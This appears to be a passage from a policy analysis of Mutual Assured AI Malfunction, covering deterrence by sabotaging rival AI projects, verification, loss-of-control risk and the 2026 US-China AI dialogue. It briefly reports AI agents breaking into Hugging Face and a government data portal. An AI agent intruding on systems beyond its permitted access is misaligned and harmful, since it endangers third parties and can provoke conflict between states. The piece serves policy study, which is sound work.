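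Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race, because the state might choose less alarming research methods or spend money on protection instead of research. But if the protection works well enough, it could make racing worthwhile. Suppose racing is worth −5 when sabotage is 95 per cent likely to succeed. If the state spends another 30 on protection and cuts that likelihood to 50 per cent, racing is worth 10.

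Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the closest counterpart to a second-strike force is a means of sabotage that still works after the rival has repaired its software and guarded its buildings. This is harder to maintain than a hidden submarine, because a rival that finds a cyber intrusion can usually block it.

MAIM might be more stable than a nuclear standoff in one respect, because striking first gives little protection. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a spiral in which each side attacks the other's project because it expects its own to be attacked. This resembles Schelling's reciprocal fear, but destroying a rival's data centre does not destroy its hackers or missiles, so the rival can still sabotage the attacker's project. The spiral would become much more dangerous if the AI in that data centre were also the rival's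 best means of hacking, because a first strike would then weaken the rival's ability to retaliate.

### Whether a rival could see the danger in time

AI Frontiers argues that the things governments can observe most easily, such as chips and data centres, are poor guides to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model it had developed for much less than comparable American ones, partly by using better algorithms, which satellites cannot detect. Monitoring is also difficult because at least a dozen American laboratories are developing advanced models, often at several sites. Chinese laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate than American ones, although China's leading companies publish many of their models.

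The DeepSeek example shows that officials can miss an important advance, but that advance helped a Chinese company catch up and did not bring it close to dominance. A recursion of the size Hendrycks and colleagues describe would need huge numbers of chips to run all the copies of the AI, so it would be harder to hide than one clever training method.

Detecting a large AI project is easier than determining its purpose. Suppose one in 20 of a rival's big new AI projects is a bid for dominance. If intelligence agencies raise the alarm over 80 per cent of the dangerous projects and 10 per cent of the harmless ones, about 30 per cent of their alarms are correct. A government that attacked after every alarm would mostly attack harmless projects. If inspections cut false alarms to 1 per cent of harmless projects, about 81 per cent of alarms would be correct.

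Hendrycks and Khoja say that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM at least gives states a reason to accept inspections. They are right that governments would spy on each other anyway. But a government with poor information and no plan for sabotage might wait, whereas one with cyberweapons ready and a doctrine for using them is more likely to act on a mistake.

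The faster AI progresses, the worse this problem becomes. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months or years. Even with a tenfold speed-up, a government that took six weeks to detect the recursion, debate it and act would let its rival make more than a year of ordinary progress. Slower progress would leave more time to respond, but it would also make sabotage less necessary, because a lead of a few months would be unlikely to be decisive.

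### Where to draw the line

Wildeford and Delaney point out that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a missile launch. A state could advance towards superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a confrontation. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion is a usable red line, and that deterrence can work without a precise one. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

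The comparison with the power grid is weaker than it looks, because someone who attacks a grid knows that the attack is hostile, while a company that hands one more research task to its AI may not think it is doing anything unusual. A laboratory could also easily evade the definition of "fully autonomous" research by leaving a few people nominally in charge.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state can use early, limited sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far. This works only if the rival realizes it was sabotaged. But Hendrycks and colleagues recommend some attacks because they leave few signs, and note that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide them. An engineer who thinks a bad result came from a bug will fix the bug and carry on. Once both sides know about MAIM, a laboratory might also make the opposite mistake and blame an ordinary failure on a foreign government.

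### Stolen models and buried data centres

A trained AI model is a set of files containing its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. The theft would help China keep up, so an American lead might never become large enough to justify sabotage. A commenter defending MAIM beneath their article replies that theft can itself count as sabotage, because it narrows the gap.

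Stealing a rival's AI model could keep the rival from dominating, but it would not reduce the danger of losing control of the AI, since two governments would then be running the same hazardous system. Theft would also help only a state with enough chips to run the model. Russia could steal a model and still be unable to run it on the same scale.

Bombing a data centre does not eliminate a model if the developer keeps a copy elsewhere, but it does destroy the chips, which are much harder to replace. A physical attack could therefore interrupt a recursion for months or years, although it would not erase what the developer had learned.

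Wildeford and Delaney also raise the possibility that states could spread training over many sites or move it underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. A rival could sabotage the site during construction. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile enough for a powerful state to block it for months or years.

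For now the defenders seem to have the stronger argument. Dispersal is a more serious long-term threat to MAIM than burial, because AI that needs fewer chips could run in smaller buildings that attract no attention. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that AI development may one day be less centralised, and want inspections to take over by then.

"Superintelligence Strategy", which proposes MAIM, also calls for companies to guard model weights much more closely to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. That is hard to reconcile with MAIM, which requires the same companies to remain open to sabotage by foreign governments. A laboratory might be secure enough to stop a terrorist group and still be vulnerable to Chinese intelligence, but it would be very hard to aim for that level of security deliberately, and few company directors would want to justify it to their shareholders.

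### Whether the threat is believable

A state considering sabotage is still intact, so it has much to lose from retaliation. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and Wildeford and Delaney think a missile strike on a data centre would be even more dangerous. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

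Whether China's leaders would attack an American AI project would depend heavily on how sure they were that it would lead to American domination. Suppose domination would do China 100 units of harm, and its leaders see a one-in-three chance that the project will lead to it. An attack with a 60 per cent chance of success then prevents 20 units of harm on average. If the attack carries a 5 per cent chance of a war that would do 500 units of harm, the expected harm from war is 25 units, and China should hold back. If its leaders instead see a two-in-three chance of domination, the attack prevents 40 units on average, and China has a reason to go ahead. The threat is therefore least believable early in the project, when the evidence is weak and a warning would be most useful.

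Hendrycks and Khoja argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence is the real aggression, which makes sabotage a form of self-defence. They reject the RAND critics' description of MAIM as "unilateral and coercive". They also expect attitudes to change as governments come to understand the stakes, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. A government may well come to see its rival's project as aggression, but the rival may not agree. A country whose data centre has just been bombed will probably not care much whether the attacker considers it self-defence.

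Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The example is discouraging because neither Stuxnet nor the 2025 bombing settled the dispute, which had become a war by February 2026. Iran, unlike China, also had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

Fear of covert sabotage seems likely to make both countries somewhat more cautious, much as fear of espionage does. It is much less likely to stop either country from building an AI that it considers essential to its survival.

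### Restraint, resilience and riding it out

Wildeford and Delaney mention one alternative, in which the leading state threatens massive retaliation for any sabotage, protects its laboratories and hides their progress. They call this risky, and it would give the rival good reason to expect the worst.

Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, prefers mutual restraint and resilience. With restraint, each side would avoid the projects and claims most likely to frighten the other. Resilience, for example from better cyber defences and nuclear forces that could still retaliate, would make a state harder to dominate even if its rival moved ahead. In the last chapter's example, a state attacked because it expected its chance of survival to fall from 0.9 to 0.1. If resilience kept its later chance at 0.5, waiting would be better than attacking, which was worth 0.3 to it.

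RAND's "AGI Rideout" strategy takes its name from nuclear planning, where riding out an attack means absorbing it before deciding how to respond. Under the strategy, a state would prepare to live through a period in which a rival had AGI. It could do much of this preparation without knowing how far its rival had progressed, and it would not have to choose a red line or a moment to attack.

Resilience is therefore a sensible investment whether or not MAIM works. It suits the United States and China much better than a small country with few defenses. It also gives less protection against an AI that escapes its developers' control, because an accident in a rival's project could be catastrophic for every country. Only restraint, or some way of stopping the dangerous project, makes such an accident less likely.

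### What inspectors would have to check

A stronger form of restraint would be an agreement to limit certain kinds of AI development, with inspections to catch cheating. Chips are the obvious thing to count because they are physical objects and only a few companies make them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest chips that can report their location, and AI systems that would inspect a data centre's code on site and report only whether it broke the rules, so that no foreign official saw its secrets. The two governments might also share switches that could turn a project off.

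How accurately inspectors would have to track chips depends on how many a dangerous project needs. Suppose a country has 5 million advanced chips and such a project needs 100,000. Inspectors would have to account for more than 98 per cent of the chips to rule it out. If better algorithms cut the requirement to 10,000, that share would rise to more than 99.8 per cent. An agreement would therefore be easier to verify if governments reached it soon, while AI still needs large data centres.

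AI Frontiers objects that AI inspectors do not exist yet and may arrive too late. Each government would also have to trust that the other had not tampered with the inspecting software. Hendrycks and Khoja call the early work on verification promising, but they doubt that rivals would accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect violations and stop them. They think the threat of sabotage would push governments towards inspections and then help enforce the agreement.

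They may be right about enforcement, but agreeing to inspections would be difficult. A government that fears sabotage has a reason to hide its data centres, and its rival would learn from inspections exactly where they were and how they worked. One side would have to offer protection from sabotage in exchange for openness, and the other would have to believe the offer.

### What the US-China dialogue has produced

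The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, though about more modest matters. They held the first official dialogue of this series in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report.

After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The Chinese text said "AI". Neither text mentioned limits on AI development.

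The channel could still be useful. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes the technology analyst Paul Triolo, who thinks one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face and an Australian government data portal. If they had broken into a Chinese laboratory, Beijing might reasonably have taken it for deliberate American sabotage. The more seriously governments take MAIM, the more they need a quick way to explain such an accident.

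The United States and China have not yet published a definition of an incident or said who would answer a call, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Triolo says that each country would first need rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a Chinese state-media account, called for the next talks to settle what counts as a major risk, how quickly each side must report an incident, and what happens if a side fails to report one.

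Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this agreement. The agreement covers more than Biden and Xi's 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons, but both governments put that pledge in writing.

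The two countries are still competing hard. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American restrictions on AI chips among the strains on their relationship. The Straits Times quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as calling an AI arms-control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". In the next round, scheduled for 27 November, Bessent aimed to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Sharing testing methods would not restrain the race by itself, but inspectors would need some of the same methods if the two governments ever agreed on limits.
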